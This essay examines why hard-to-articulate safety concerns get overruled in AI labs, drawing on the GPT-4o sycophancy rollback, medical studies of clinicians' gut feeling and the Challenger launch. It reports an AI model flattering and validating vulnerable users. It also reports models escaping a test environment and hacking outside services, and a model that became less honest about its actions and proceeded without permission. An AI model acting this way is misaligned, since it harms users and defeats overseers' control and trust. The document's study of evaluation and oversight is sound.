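# Why well-founded but inarticulate safety concerns get overruled inside AI organizations

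## What an inarticulate but well-founded safety concern is

An inarticulate safety concern is a warning from someone who believes that something is unsafe but cannot yet say what would fail, how, or how likely the failure is. Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) sometimes get such warnings from the people who train and test their models, and managers must decide how much weight to give them. For example, before OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in its chatbot ChatGPT, in April 2025, some of the company's expert testers said that the new version seemed slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway and began to withdraw it three days later.

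### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Much of the public record comes from OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), a post-mortem that the company published a week after it launched the update in question. A model is sycophantic when it flatters users or agrees with them at the expense of being right or useful. The update combined several changes, including to the use of user feedback, memory and fresher data, and each had looked beneficial by itself. One change added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. A reward signal is a score that training uses to make some kinds of response more likely and others less. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

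OpenAI ran four kinds of check on a candidate model before launch. It ran offline evaluations (tests, usually scored, of what a model can do or tends to do) on fixed datasets covering mathematics, coding, chat performance, personality and general usefulness. Experienced model designers also spent a lot of time talking with the candidate. In these spot checks, which OpenAI informally calls "vibe checks", the designers judge whether responses feel helpful, respectful and faithful to the Model Spec, the company's written description of how its models should behave, and look for problems that automated tests miss. Safety evaluations could block a launch, but they mostly covered direct harm by a malicious user and the model's answers on subjects such as suicide and health. OpenAI also tested for hallucination and deception, though more to track progress than to stop a release. Finally, it ran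 a small A/B test, giving some users the new version and looking at their ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage.

The offline evaluations generally looked good, and the A/B users seemed to like the model. Users were also more likely to return daily to this version, which staff called HH, according to *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation that drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. The product team had come to treat that rate of return as an important measure. But some expert testers reported that the model's behavior "felt" slightly off. They were more worried about tone and style than about sycophancy as such, according to OpenAI, and no launch evaluation tracked sycophancy.

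OpenAI said it had to decide whether to hold back an update with good test results "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers". It launched the update because users who had tried the model had responded well. The rollout ran from Thursday 24 April to Friday. By Sunday the company saw that the model was misbehaving, and late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before a conversation. On Monday 28 April it began a full rollback to the previous version, which took about a day.

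ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first, shorter explanation. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) collects some of the users' reports. In one, a user claimed to have stopped taking medication and to be hearing radio signals through the walls, and ChatGPT replied that it was proud of them for speaking their truth. OpenAI concluded that the launch had been "the wrong call". The software developer Simon Willison agreed, and wrote in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the mistake was letting automated evaluations and A/B tests overrule the vibe checks.

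### The terms

A threat model states who or what causes a harm, by which steps, and how severe the harm is. For HH, it might have said that the ratings signal trains the model to validate whatever users tell it, so a user with a delusional belief has that belief confirmed every day, stops taking medication, and ends up in hospital. Nothing in the public record suggests that any tester offered such an account before the launch, which is why their concern counts as inarticulate.

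A concern is well-founded if it comes from a process that tends to detect real danger, judged by what people knew at the time. How well someone can explain the concern does not determine whether it is well-founded. For example, a designer who knows the Model Spec closely and has talked with many versions of a model may notice a real fault without being able to describe it. Researchers have studied when such expert intuition deserves trust.

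Someone overrules a concern when they hear it, have the authority to act on it, and go ahead without changing the plan. OpenAI's description of its choice shows fairly clearly that someone with that authority weighed the testers' remarks and released the update unchanged. Overruling a concern is not in itself a mistake, because managers who never did it would ship very little.

### Degrees of articulacy

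The least articulate concern is a feeling that a version of a model is off. A slightly more articulate one names an anomaly, so the person can point to something in the behavior that shouldn't be there but can't say what harm it would do. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI's staff were able to name an anomaly in HH. By their account, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, Model Behavior, did the vibe check, and the problem with HH was that it was too eager to keep the conversation going and validated users in over-the-top language. Three employees told the reporters that the team had created a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy problem.

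A suspected cause adds an explanation. OpenAI's teams had one soon after the launch, when they analyzed the update and found that training had relied too heavily on exchanges that users liked. If a tester had said in mid-April that the thumbs-up data was probably teaching the model to flatter, that would also have been a suspected cause, even without proof.

A full threat model with a probability requires much more. Later in 2025 OpenAI estimated that around 0.07% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week show possible signs of psychosis or mania, which Hill and Valentino-DeVries convert to 560,000 people. Even that figure counts people in distress, whether or not the chatbot harmed them. In an A/B test with 100,000 users (an invented size, since OpenAI gave none), about 70 would show such signs at that rate whichever version they used. A version that raised the rate by a tenth would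 add seven cases, but chance alone moves a count of 70 by about eight in either direction. The test would probably have missed the effect even if OpenAI had been looking for it, and in the spring of 2025 the company was not yet searching conversations for psychological distress.

Unease and a named anomaly both count as inarticulate here because neither includes an explanation of the harm. A suspected cause is a borderline case.

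### What the subject leaves out

Some testers have doubts but keep quiet, unlike GPT-4o's testers, who spoke up. Managers can't overrule a concern they never heard, and silence needs a different remedy from a bad decision.

Commercial pressure can also override clear warnings. Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), a filing in a lawsuit over harm to a ChatGPT user, alleges that chief executive Sam Altman personally overruled the safety team and squeezed months of GPT-4o safety testing into one week because of competition. These are a plaintiff's allegations, not findings. If they are true, a better explanation from the safety team would probably not have saved the testing time. HH's good numbers were also good for business, so it is hard to tell from outside why the testers lost. They may have lost because they could not explain their concern, because the company wanted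 the expected business gains, or both. The Slack channel is some evidence that naming the problem was not enough.

Some anxiety has no basis. If someone feels uneasy before every launch, their unease gives no information about any particular launch, because it does not vary with the danger. This is true even if the feeling is sincere and strong and the person is an expert.

Disagreement about values can also look like a safety concern. In 2020 OpenAI's staff argued over Replika, an app for making chatbot companions that ran on the company's technology. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research, thought the arrangement was risky, while others held that adults should be free to do as they liked. More evidence about the app would not have settled whether adults should have that freedom. But the argument was also partly about facts. Krueger had tested the technology with questions about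 eating disorders and suicidal thoughts and found that it sometimes gave disturbing, detailed guidance. Krueger could explain that part of the concern clearly, and later told the Times that some harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen".

### Why the outcome does not settle it

Suppose a tester's unease reliably picks out versions with a one-in-five chance of doing serious harm. Managers who launch those versions will see nothing go wrong about four times out of five, and may conclude that the tester worries too much, even though the concern was equally well-founded each time. It is just as easy to make the reverse mistake and treat a concern as well-founded because the release went badly. A colleague who objects to every release will have objected to HH, but the rollback doesn't show that the objection was well-founded.

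Hindsight bias makes both mistakes harder to avoid. Once people know how something turned out, they tend to think it was more predictable than it was, and they may remember their own doubts as sharper than they were. Both main accounts of the GPT-4o launch were written after the rollback. OpenAI wrote that the testers' assessments "were hinting at something important", but the feedback it reports hearing beforehand was mostly about tone. The Times article appeared seven months later, when OpenAI faced five wrongful-death lawsuits.

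The size of the later harm is also a poor guide because that harm cannot simply be attributed to HH. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, three of whom died, but HH was in general use for only a few days. GG, the version that OpenAI restored, was also too sycophantic, though less so than HH. Altman said that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic, and GG was one of them.

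### Whether GPT-4o passes the test

Given what OpenAI knew in April 2025, the testers' concern looks well-founded. A researcher had described the risk of "sycophant models" in 2021. The Model Spec told models not to be sycophantic, and people inside the company had been discussing the risk in GPT-4o for some time. In March, Altman had forwarded to colleagues puzzling emails from users who said that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. The testers, whose job was to know how the model should behave, talked with HH and thought it seemed off.

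The evidence against the testers' concern was weaker than it looked, because no launch evaluation measured sycophancy. The A/B test measured approval, which a flattering model is good at getting, so the results would have been much the same whether or not the testers were right.

Nobody outside OpenAI knows how often the testers had described a version as "off" that later proved harmless. What they said about GG in March isn't public either. If they passed it without complaint, their judgement was less reliable than the HH episode alone suggests. Georgetown Law's list of open questions includes what the company knew about sycophancy before the launch and who authorized the release. Some answers may yet come out. Tech Times' *ChatGPT Faces 42-State Probe* (2026) reported that 42 state attorneys general subpoenaed OpenAI's records on sycophancy in June 2026.

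It is less certain that the concern was inarticulate. OpenAI wrote that hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, but the Times reports that the team discussed sycophancy by name before the launch decision. Both accounts can be true if the word never got from the Slack channel to the people who made that decision. In that case, OpenAI was as inarticulate as its testers, because it had a rule against sycophancy but no test for it. Anthropic, a rival lab, had built a sycophancy evaluation in 2022, and OpenAI was already working on its own. A hold, meaning a temporary and reversible stop while someone examines a concern, might have given OpenAI time to finish its test or borrow one. That might not have worked, because early sycophancy tests mostly checked whether a model echoes a user's stated opinions and could have missed gushing praise.

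### Who can stop a launch or a training run

Senior people hold the formal power at OpenAI. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its policy on severe risks from the most advanced models, a Safety Advisory Group of company leaders recommends safeguards and the leadership approves or rejects them. A board committee oversees those decisions and has the authority to delay a release until safety concerns are dealt with. The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, told the Associated Press that its remit goes well beyond existential risks. Fortune (2025), which carried the interview, gave a chatbot that damages people's mental health as an example of what the committee could halt. OpenAI reviewed personality and tone more loosely in April 2025, but it has since promised to let qualitative signals block a launch.

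Labs can stop training as well. In August 2026 OpenAI disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, the stage of training that uses reward signals, on its latest models intended for release, and said its largest planned run was still on hold. The pause followed a July incident in which OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face and four other services (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic paused training too, according to a September report in Fortune (2026). Later that month OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that labs be required to write structured safety documents before continuing any such run on a frontier model. *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article by 卜 on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, reports that the head or a vice president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist would each hold a veto.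 It adds that OpenAI was still putting the rules into practice.

OpenAI also cancelled a launch that September. Pearl (2026), in *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety*, relays a Wall Street Journal report that the model had become less honest about what it had done and more likely to push ahead with tasks without asking the user's permission. The people who stopped that release could name what was wrong with the model, whereas GPT-4o's testers had to make their case with a feeling about its tone.

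## When an expert's unexplained unease is good evidence

People can often recognize something without being able to say how. Most people can pick out a friend's face in a crowd but couldn't describe it well enough for a stranger to find it. In *The Tacit Dimension* (1966), the philosopher Michael Polanyi summed up this sort of tacit knowledge in the phrase "we can know more than we can tell". A tester's sense that something is wrong with an AI model may rest on tacit knowledge of how the model normally behaves. But people also have strong feelings about things they know little about, and psychologists and medical researchers have studied how to tell when a feeling is based on knowledge.

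### How experts notice trouble

In the 1980s the psychologist Gary Klein and two colleagues studied how commanders of firefighting crews make decisions. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) reports that the commanders usually thought of only one option, though the researchers had expected them to compare two. The commanders recognized the situation from patterns they had learned over more than ten years, imagined how the obvious response would play out, and changed it if they foresaw a problem.

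An expert's unease starts when the situation doesn't fit the expected pattern. In Klein's best-known case, a lieutenant led a crew into a house to put out what seemed to be a small kitchen fire. Water had little effect on it, the living room was too hot for a fire of that size, and the fire was unusually quiet. The lieutenant felt something was wrong and ordered everyone out. Soon afterwards the floor collapsed, because the main fire was in the basement. The lieutenant had not suspected a basement fire and attributed the decision to a sixth sense.

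Nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit had a similar skill. They could detect life-threatening infections in infants before blood tests came back positive, but could not at first tell researchers how. The researchers took them through specific incidents in detail and identified the cues they were using. Some of these cues had not appeared in published research, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. The findings later went into a training program for new nurses.

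A tester who can't tell a manager why a model worries them may still be right. The manager may learn more by going through specific conversations with the model and asking the tester where the unease began.

### The two conditions

Klein's co-author, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, had spent much of his career showing how often intuition fails, and both men expected to disagree. But they agreed on two conditions for trusting a professional's intuition. The environment must be regular enough to offer valid cues, signs with a stable relationship to what happens next. The person must also have practiced enough to learn those cues, with quick, clear feedback.

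Firefighting and medicine are fairly regular in this sense. A building about to collapse probably shows early signs, and so does an infant with an infection. Share prices are different because a share's current price would already reflect any public information that could predict its future price. A regular environment can still involve a lot of luck. Good poker players lose many hands, but they can learn which bets are favorable.

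Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early 20th-century physician who often had intuitions about which patients on a ward were about to develop typhoid. The physician checked by feeling the patients' tongues without washing hands in between, which infected the patients and made the intuitions keep coming true.

Confidence is not one of the conditions, because a wrong intuition can feel the same as a right one. Suppose a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Nearly everyone first thinks that the ball costs 10 cents, and about half the students at top American universities give that answer, but the ball costs 5 cents. Kahneman had run into the same problem in the Israeli army, where his job included interviewing candidates for officer training. He felt sure of how each candidate would do, even after statistics from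 the training school showed that the assessments were nearly worthless.

When a tester is worried, a manager can usefully ask how many models the tester has examined and how they found out whether their earlier worries were right. The manager learns little from asking how sure the tester is.

Some good evidence supports managers who prefer formal tests to intuition. Kahneman and Klein cite a review of 136 studies, mostly in medicine and clinical psychology, that compared experts' judgements with those of simple formulas. The formulas were more accurate in 63 studies and the experts in 8, with no real difference in the other 65. One reason is that people may judge the same case differently on different days. But a formula needs a good list of variables, a measurable outcome, a body of similar cases and fairly stable conditions. Labs can meet those requirements for a familiar fault, but not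 easily for one that nobody has thought to measure.

### Doctors' gut feelings about sick children

The best measurement of how useful unexplained unease is as evidence comes from general practice. *Clinicians’ gut feeling about serious infections in children* (Van den Bruel, Thompson and colleagues, 2012) analyzed 3,890 children and teenagers who had seen a doctor in Flanders, Belgium, with an acute illness. At the end of each consultation, before any further test or referral, the doctor recorded two judgements. The clinical impression was the doctor's view of whether the illness was serious, based on the history, observation and examination. The gut feeling was an intuitive sense that something was wrong, even if the doctor was unsure why. The researchers then used hospital records to identify which patients had spent at least a day in hospital with a serious infection such as pneumonia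 or meningitis. A panel that didn't know what the doctors had recorded settled the diagnoses.

Doctors' clinical impression was that 3,369 children were not seriously ill. Six of them later went into hospital with a serious infection.

| | Serious infection | No serious infection |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor had a gut feeling | 2 | 44 |
| Doctor had no gut feeling | 4 | 3,319 |
| Total | 6 | 3,363 |

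A likelihood ratio is how many times more often a signal appears when the danger is real than when it is not, so a ratio of 1 means the signal carries no information. The doctors had a gut feeling about 2 of the 6 children with a serious infection (33.3%) and about 44 of the 3,363 without one (1.308%), which gives a likelihood ratio of 25.5.

Most of the alarms were still false. Of the 3,369 children whose illness looked mild, 6 had a serious infection, which is odds of about 1 to 560. Multiplying those odds by 25.5 gives about 1 to 22, which matches the 2 true alarms and 44 false ones. A gut feeling therefore raised the probability of a serious infection from about 0.2% to 4.4%. Van den Bruel and colleagues thought this was high enough that a doctor with a gut feeling should have to examine the child fully, get advice from someone more experienced and tell the parents what to watch for.

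The absence of a gut feeling was much weaker evidence. The doctors had no gut feeling about four of the six infected children, and the same arithmetic gives a likelihood ratio of about 0.7 for its absence, which is almost no information. If AI testers are similar, a lab should not be much reassured when they have no complaints.

The figure of 25.5 is imprecise (95% confidence interval 7.9 to 82) because it depends on only two children. The doctors also referred children more often when they had a gut feeling, and extra tests in hospital may have found infections that would otherwise have gone unrecorded.

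### Weaker results elsewhere

Later studies found a weaker signal. Turnbull, Lucas and colleagues (2018), in *What gives rise to clinician gut feeling, its influence on management decisions*, followed 8,394 children in England who had a cough and a respiratory infection. Clinicians had a gut feeling that something was wrong with 20% of these children, compared with about 3% of all the children in the Flanders study. Within 30 days, 1.8% of the children who prompted this feeling went into hospital, compared with 0.7% of the rest. The study's counts imply a likelihood ratio of only about 1.9. After Turnbull and colleagues adjusted for other factors, including wheezing and whether the chest drew in with each breath, gut feeling no longer predicted admission.

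The English clinicians seem to have used "gut feeling" more loosely, often for children who were visibly ill. But the researchers still found no clear link with admission when they looked only at cases where the clinician had a gut feeling and also rated the illness as mild, which is close to the Flemish definition. The two studies don't flatly contradict each other, because admission for any respiratory infection is a cruder outcome than a confirmed serious infection. Together, though, they suggest that 25.5 is near the top of what to expect.

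In England, clinicians' unease mostly duplicated signs they had already written down, so it added little once the researchers adjusted for those signs. Unease is likely to add more when the formal assessment leaves out something important.

*Value of parental concern and clinician's gut feeling* (Urbane, Gaidule-Logina and colleagues, 2019) studied 162 feverish children in the emergency department of a hospital in Riga, Latvia. Doctors' gut feeling had a likelihood ratio of 3.1 for serious bacterial infection. The ratio was 4.9 for qualified paediatricians and 2.4 for trainees. This fits the idea that practice matters, but the groups were small, and in Flanders experienced doctors' gut feelings were no more accurate than their juniors'. Many of the Riga doctors could probably have explained their concern, because in 21 of the 23 cases where they correctly suspected a serious infection, they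 had also noted a recognized warning sign such as drowsiness or shortness of breath.

### Nurses' worry

Hospitals often accept a nurse's worry as a reason to call for help when other signs look normal, although *When Nurses Worry* (Byrne, Massey et al., 2025) points out that the meaning of "worry" isn't always clear. *Nurses' worry or concern and early recognition of deteriorating patients* (Douw et al., 2015) reviewed the research and found 37 signs and symptoms behind such worry, grouped into 10 indicators. Nurses often described being worried before a patient's vital signs changed, but the evidence was retrospective, so hindsight bias may have inflated it.

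Romero-Brufau, Gaines and colleagues avoided that problem in *The fifth vital sign?* (2019) by having nurses in four units of an American hospital score their worry about each patient from 0 to 4 at the start of a shift and again whenever their view changed. The study covered 31,159 patient-shifts. A score of 3 or 4 had a likelihood ratio of 17.8 for transfer to intensive care in the next 24 hours, and a score of 4 had a ratio of 40.4. Even so, only 5.8% of patients with the highest score went to intensive care on a given day.

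The nurses look much more accurate by another measure. Reviewers who did not know the scores examined 492 cases in which nurses had suspected deterioration. In 77% of them, the reviewers agreed that the patient was getting significantly worse and would have benefited from a doctor's visit. The nurses were usually right that something was wrong, even though it seldom became an emergency. An AI tester could have a similar record, if most of their concerns were about real faults but few of those faults led to serious harm.

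Nurses with over a year's experience were right 79% of the time, compared with 68% for newer nurses. Romero-Brufau and colleagues note that nurses observe patients closely for long periods and get rapid, consistent feedback, much as Kahneman and Klein's conditions require. The researchers could not tell how much of the worry was intuition and how much was conscious reasoning. Nurses called a colleague about nearly every patient with a high score, and some transfers may have happened because of those calls.

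The share of alarms that turn out to be true depends on how common the danger is as well as on the likelihood ratio:

| Study | How common the outcome was | Likelihood ratio | Share of alarms that were true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Van den Bruel and colleagues (illness looked mild) | 0.2% | 25.5 | 4.4% |
| Turnbull and colleagues | 0.9% | 1.9 | 1.8% |
| Urbane and colleagues | 28% | 3.1 | 55% |
| Romero-Brufau and colleagues (score of 3 or 4) | 0.15% a day | 17.8 | 2.6% |

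The Riga doctors' gut feelings were a much weaker signal than the Flemish doctors', but more than half of their alarms were correct because serious infection was so common among their patients. In AI, too, the chance that a tester's unease is correct depends on how common serious faults are as well as on the tester. If one candidate model in 20 had a serious fault, a tester with the Flemish doctors' likelihood ratio would be right about 57% of the time when uneasy, and one with the Riga doctors' ratio about 14%. Nobody has published real figures for how common such faults are or how reliable testers' unease is.

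Several worried testers are better evidence than one only to the extent that they reached their judgments separately. If each of two testers' worries has a likelihood ratio of 5 and their errors are independent, the combined ratio is 25. If the second tester became worried after reading the first one's comments, the combined ratio could be barely more than 5.

Acting on nurses' worry may also save lives. Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives* describes CONCERN, a system that scores each patient's risk every hour, partly from how often and when nurses check on them. Nurses watch a patient more closely when something bothers them, so the system can detect their concern without anyone explaining it. In a randomized trial across 74 hospital units, 0.55% of patients in units with the system died in hospital, compared with 0.95% in the other units,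 according to NEJM Journal Watch. The trial tested the nurses' behavior and the software together, so it does not show the effect of the nurses' worry alone.

Researchers can sometimes turn this sort of unease into a checklist. *Changes in vital signs of hospitalized patients* (Sebat, Sebat and colleagues, 2026) examined 4,581 patients for whom staff had called an emergency team. Eight simple observations, such as cold skin, labored breathing and jaundice, predicted death within a day better than a standard score that relies mainly on vital signs. When comparing a patient who died with one who survived, the observations ranked the patient who died as more at risk 79% of the time, against 70% for the standard score. The data came from one hospital, and the researchers tested their model on the same patients they used to build it, so it may do less well elsewhere.

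### Which AI staff meet the conditions

People who test a chatbot's everyday behavior meet both conditions fairly well. They talk with one version after another, and once a version launches, millions of users react to it. GPT-4o's testers could find out within days that their unease had been justified.

Their feedback has gaps, though. If managers hold back a version of a model because of a concern, nobody learns whether that version would have done harm. Slow effects on users are also hard to see from inside a lab, so a tester could be a good judge of a model's tone but a poor judge of what six months of that tone would do to a lonely person. Kahneman and Klein call this fractionated expertise, and they think it is normal among professionals. Auditors, for instance, may be good at checking money owed to a company and much worse at spotting fraud.

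A new training method can also make the environment less regular. A habit of speech that signaled trouble in last year's models may be harmless in this year's, and a tester who relies on the old cue will raise false alarms until they learn that it no longer signals trouble.

Someone who fears a kind of catastrophe that has never happened is in a much worse position, because they have had no feedback. They learn little from another year without one, since a quiet year is likely whether the annual risk is 1% or zero. Long-term political forecasting has a similar problem. The psychologist Philip Tetlock found that highly educated experts were no better at it than untrained newspaper readers.

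The strength of such a fear should therefore count for very little, even when a distinguished researcher has it. The fear may still be correct, but the case for it has to rest on arguments and other evidence. Smaller incidents can provide some of that evidence. When OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment in July 2026, people who had worked with them could at least check whether anything had seemed odd beforehand, though one such case gives far less practice than a nurse gets.

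### Noticing an anomaly without forecasting its result

A worried researcher might reply that they are only reporting that a model is behaving strangely, not forecasting anything. To notice that, they need to know how the model usually behaves, which they can learn without ever seeing a disaster.

The medical research gives this reply some support. Van den Bruel and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that gut feeling depends mainly on knowing what is normal, and much less on knowing the dangerous illness. That would make sense in general practice, where only 21 of the 3,890 children turned out to have a serious infection. Klein also regards recognizing anomalies as a mark of real expertise. In their joint paper, he and Kahneman distinguish this skill from judging one's own intuitions, which even experts do badly. An expert who spots an anomaly is noticing something about the world, and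 does not have to work out where the feeling came from.

But most anomalies are harmless. Parents know better than anyone what is normal for their child, and Urbane and colleagues asked them whether this illness seemed different from earlier ones. Among parents whose child had a serious bacterial infection, 83% said yes, but so did 59% of the others, which gives a likelihood ratio of just 1.4. Those parents may well have been right that the illness was unusual. It was a poor guide to danger because so many unusual illnesses pass by themselves. (The test was a hard one, since all these parents had brought a feverish child to hospital, and some answered after doctors had admitted the child.)

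Parents' concern may be more useful when someone with wider experience interprets it. In Flanders, a parent's belief that the illness was different was one of the factors most strongly linked to the doctor's gut feeling. The doctors could combine what the parent had noticed with their experience of many other sick children.

False alarms of this sort are probably common in AI, because labs build each new model to be different from the last. An experienced tester will notice many changes, most of them harmless. The reply therefore supports a modest claim, that unease from someone who knows a model well is good evidence that something has changed and that somebody should look into it. To estimate how likely the change is to hurt anyone, a lab also needs someone who knows how similar anomalies turned out, or a test of whether the change is harmful.

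### Human judgement and automated evaluations

Labs increasingly use AI models to grade other models, and some recent studies compare these grades with people's. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) reports that an automated judge and a trained human agreed on 80% of 200 responses that two small models gave to prompts from AIRBench, a safety benchmark. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement from 0 (chance) to 1 (perfect), was 0.598. The automated judge missed about a quarter of the responses that the human counted as failures.

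Government testers also check AI judges against people. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes an exercise in which bodies from several countries, including Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom, tested AI agents for fraud and for leaking sensitive information. Human annotators and two models judged whether each agent had behaved safely. The testers then counted how often a model and the humans disagreed about whether an agent had passed. They left out cases that fitted none of the set outcomes, and these were often hard even for people to assess. The annotators could see the models' verdicts, which may have increased agreement.

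Experts also miss errors. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) compares experts with AI models at finding errors in benchmarks. In one case, a question asked for all the genes that met a certain condition, but the program that produced the official answer silently left out two samples. All five models caught this error, which the experts missed. In another case, the experts added a formatting rule that the question probably didn't need. Experts and models therefore had different blind spots, which is a reason to use both and to look closely at cases where they disagree.

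All of these comparisons gave the human judges a defined task, such as scoring a response or finding an error, so they don't measure how often a tester's vague sense that a model is "off" turns out to be right. A lab could measure that by copying the nurses' method, having testers score their unease about every candidate model before launch and later checking the scores against what happened. Collecting enough data would take a long time, because the Flemish researchers got only two true alarms from 3,369 apparently mild cases, and no lab releases models at anything like that rate.

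## Who has to prove what: the burden of proof before a launch

Even if a lab measured its testers' unease as carefully as researchers measured the nurses' worry, its managers would still have to decide what to do when a tester was worried but the test results looked fine. That decision depends partly on who has the burden of proof. Organizations seldom write this down for such cases, and the people in a meeting can shift the burden without noticing.

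### Default, burden and standard

The default is what happens if nobody proves anything. Before a launch, the default may be to go ahead or to wait. The burden of proof is the duty to supply the evidence needed to override the default, so it falls on whoever wants a different outcome. The standard of proof is how strong that evidence must be. In a criminal trial, for example, the default is acquittal, the prosecution has the burden, and the standard is proof beyond reasonable doubt.

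Suppose that, on the evidence, a new model has a 30% chance of having a serious fault, and the lab's standard of proof is 80%. If the default is to launch, objectors must show that a serious fault is at least 80% likely. They can show only 30%, so the lab launches. If the default is to wait, the developers must show that the model is at least 80% likely to have no serious fault. They can show only 70%, so the lab waits. The default decides the outcome here, as it does whenever the chance of a serious fault is between 20% and 80%.

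The standard of proof can matter just as much. Suppose a tester's unease raised the chance of a serious fault from 0.2% to 4.4%, as the Flemish doctors' gut feelings did for serious infections. That would not stop a launch at a lab where objectors had to show that a fault was 80% likely. But it would stop one at a lab where developers had to show that a model was at least 99% likely to be safe, because the chance that the model was safe would fall from 99.8% to 95.6%.

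OpenAI seems to have treated launching its GPT-4o update as the default. Its managers asked whether the testers' remarks were enough to hold the update back, not whether the developers could show that the model wasn't sycophantic.

### The Challenger teleconference

The best-documented case of a burden of proof shifting from one side to the other is the launch of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart soon after liftoff on 28 January 1986, killing all seven astronauts. The Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* quotes at length from the testimony of people who had argued about the launch the night before.

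Morton Thiokol, a contractor in Utah, made the shuttle's two booster rockets in segments. Two rubber-like rings, called O-rings, sealed each joint between segments to keep hot gas from escaping through the side of the rocket. The Rogers Commission concluded that the seals in a joint of the right-hand booster had failed.

Soon after noon on 27 January, NASA postponed that day's launch to 9:38 the next morning because of crosswinds. The forecast for that time was about 26°F. The coldest O-rings on any earlier flight had been at about 53°F, in January 1985, and on that flight hot gas had got past the first ring in two joints and left black soot. Thiokol's engineers met that afternoon to discuss the forecast, and at 5:45 p.m. they called managers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which was responsible for the boosters, to say they were worried. Judson Lovingood, the deputy manager of Marshall's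 shuttle office, thought Thiokol was recommending a delay, but his boss, Stanley Reinartz, thought it was only raising questions.

A second call began at 8:45 p.m. People in Utah, at Marshall in Alabama and at the Kennedy Space Center in Florida looked at charts Thiokol had faxed. Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer who worked on the seals, explained that cold made the rings harder and slower to move into place. He compared using a cold ring to plugging a crack with a brick instead of a sponge. If the first ring sealed too late, the second might not seal at all.

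NASA asked Boisjoly several times to quantify his concern, according to his later account on the Online Ethics Center website. He told the commission that he had no data to quantify it, but that he had said he knew the conditions were "away from goodness in the current data base". Someone on the call objected that gas had also got past a ring on a flight in October 1985, when the rings were at 75°F. Boisjoly replied that the cold flight had left much more soot. When NASA asked for data to support this, he said he had only what was on the charts and had been trying to get more since October.

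Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president of engineering, then presented the company's recommendation not to launch with the O-rings below 53°F. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project at Marshall, did not accept it, as he thought the new data did not change the existing case for flying. He also objected to Thiokol proposing a new launch rule the night before a launch, after 24 flights without one. He said NASA might have to wait until April under such a rule, though he was later unsure when he had said this or whether the people in Utah had heard it. George Hardy, a senior engineering manager at Marshall, said he was "appalled" by the recommendation but would not launch against the contractor's advice.

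Joe Kilminster, who ran Thiokol's booster program, said he could not recommend a launch and asked for five minutes to talk privately with his colleagues. They talked for about half an hour. Jerry Mason, the senior Thiokol manager in the room, said they had to make a management decision. Another engineer, Arnold Thompson, sketched the joint again for the managers, and Boisjoly showed them photographs of the soot, but both gave up when they felt nobody was listening. Mason then asked Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers, including Lund, made the decision. Boisjoly testified that no engineer had spoken in favor of launching.

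The managers also had technical reasons. In earlier tests, a ring had still sealed after engineers cut an eighth of an inch out of it, so the managers thought a ring could survive three times the worst erosion on any flight so far. They also expected the second ring to seal if the first did not.

At about 11 p.m. Kilminster told NASA that the cold was a concern but the data were inconclusive, and that Thiokol now recommended launching. Reinartz asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody did so aloud. At Kennedy, Thiokol's senior representative, Allan McDonald, had argued for a delay during the break and did so again after the call. He said he wouldn't want to be the person explaining the decision to a board of inquiry if something went wrong. Nobody told the two most senior officials in the launch chain, Arnold Aldrich and Jesse Moore, about Thiokol's objections.

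When the commission's chairman, William Rogers, asked Lund why he had changed his mind, Lund said that Thiokol had always had to show NASA that it was ready to fly. He said that on that evening "we had to prove to them that we weren't ready", and that the company could not prove absolutely that the motor would fail. He did not realize until several days later that the two sides had switched roles. Boisjoly had sensed the change during the meeting. He agreed with a colleague who said that the engineers had been expected to prove beyond a shadow of a doubt that launching was unsafe.

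The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, pointed out that nobody could have supplied such a proof. The boosters had six of these joints and five of them held, so Boisjoly would have been wrong to claim that the cold would make them all fail.

### Whether the burden really shifted

NASA's managers remembered the evening differently. Mulloy denied telling Thiokol to reconsider, and Hardy thought the discussion was much like those before many other flights. Robison, Boisjoly and colleagues (2002, *Science and Engineering Ethics*) acknowledge that participants disagree about whether the burden shifted. They quote Brian Russell, another Thiokol engineer, who felt that the call was very much like an ordinary flight readiness review, and Hardy, who said that no one in their right mind would knowingly accept more risk to save a few hours.

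But they find it hard to see how NASA could have thought the shuttle was ready when it was about to fire the boosters below 40°F, the lowest temperature for which it had certified them. They think this makes sense only if the managers assumed that the flight would succeed unless the engineers could show it would fail.

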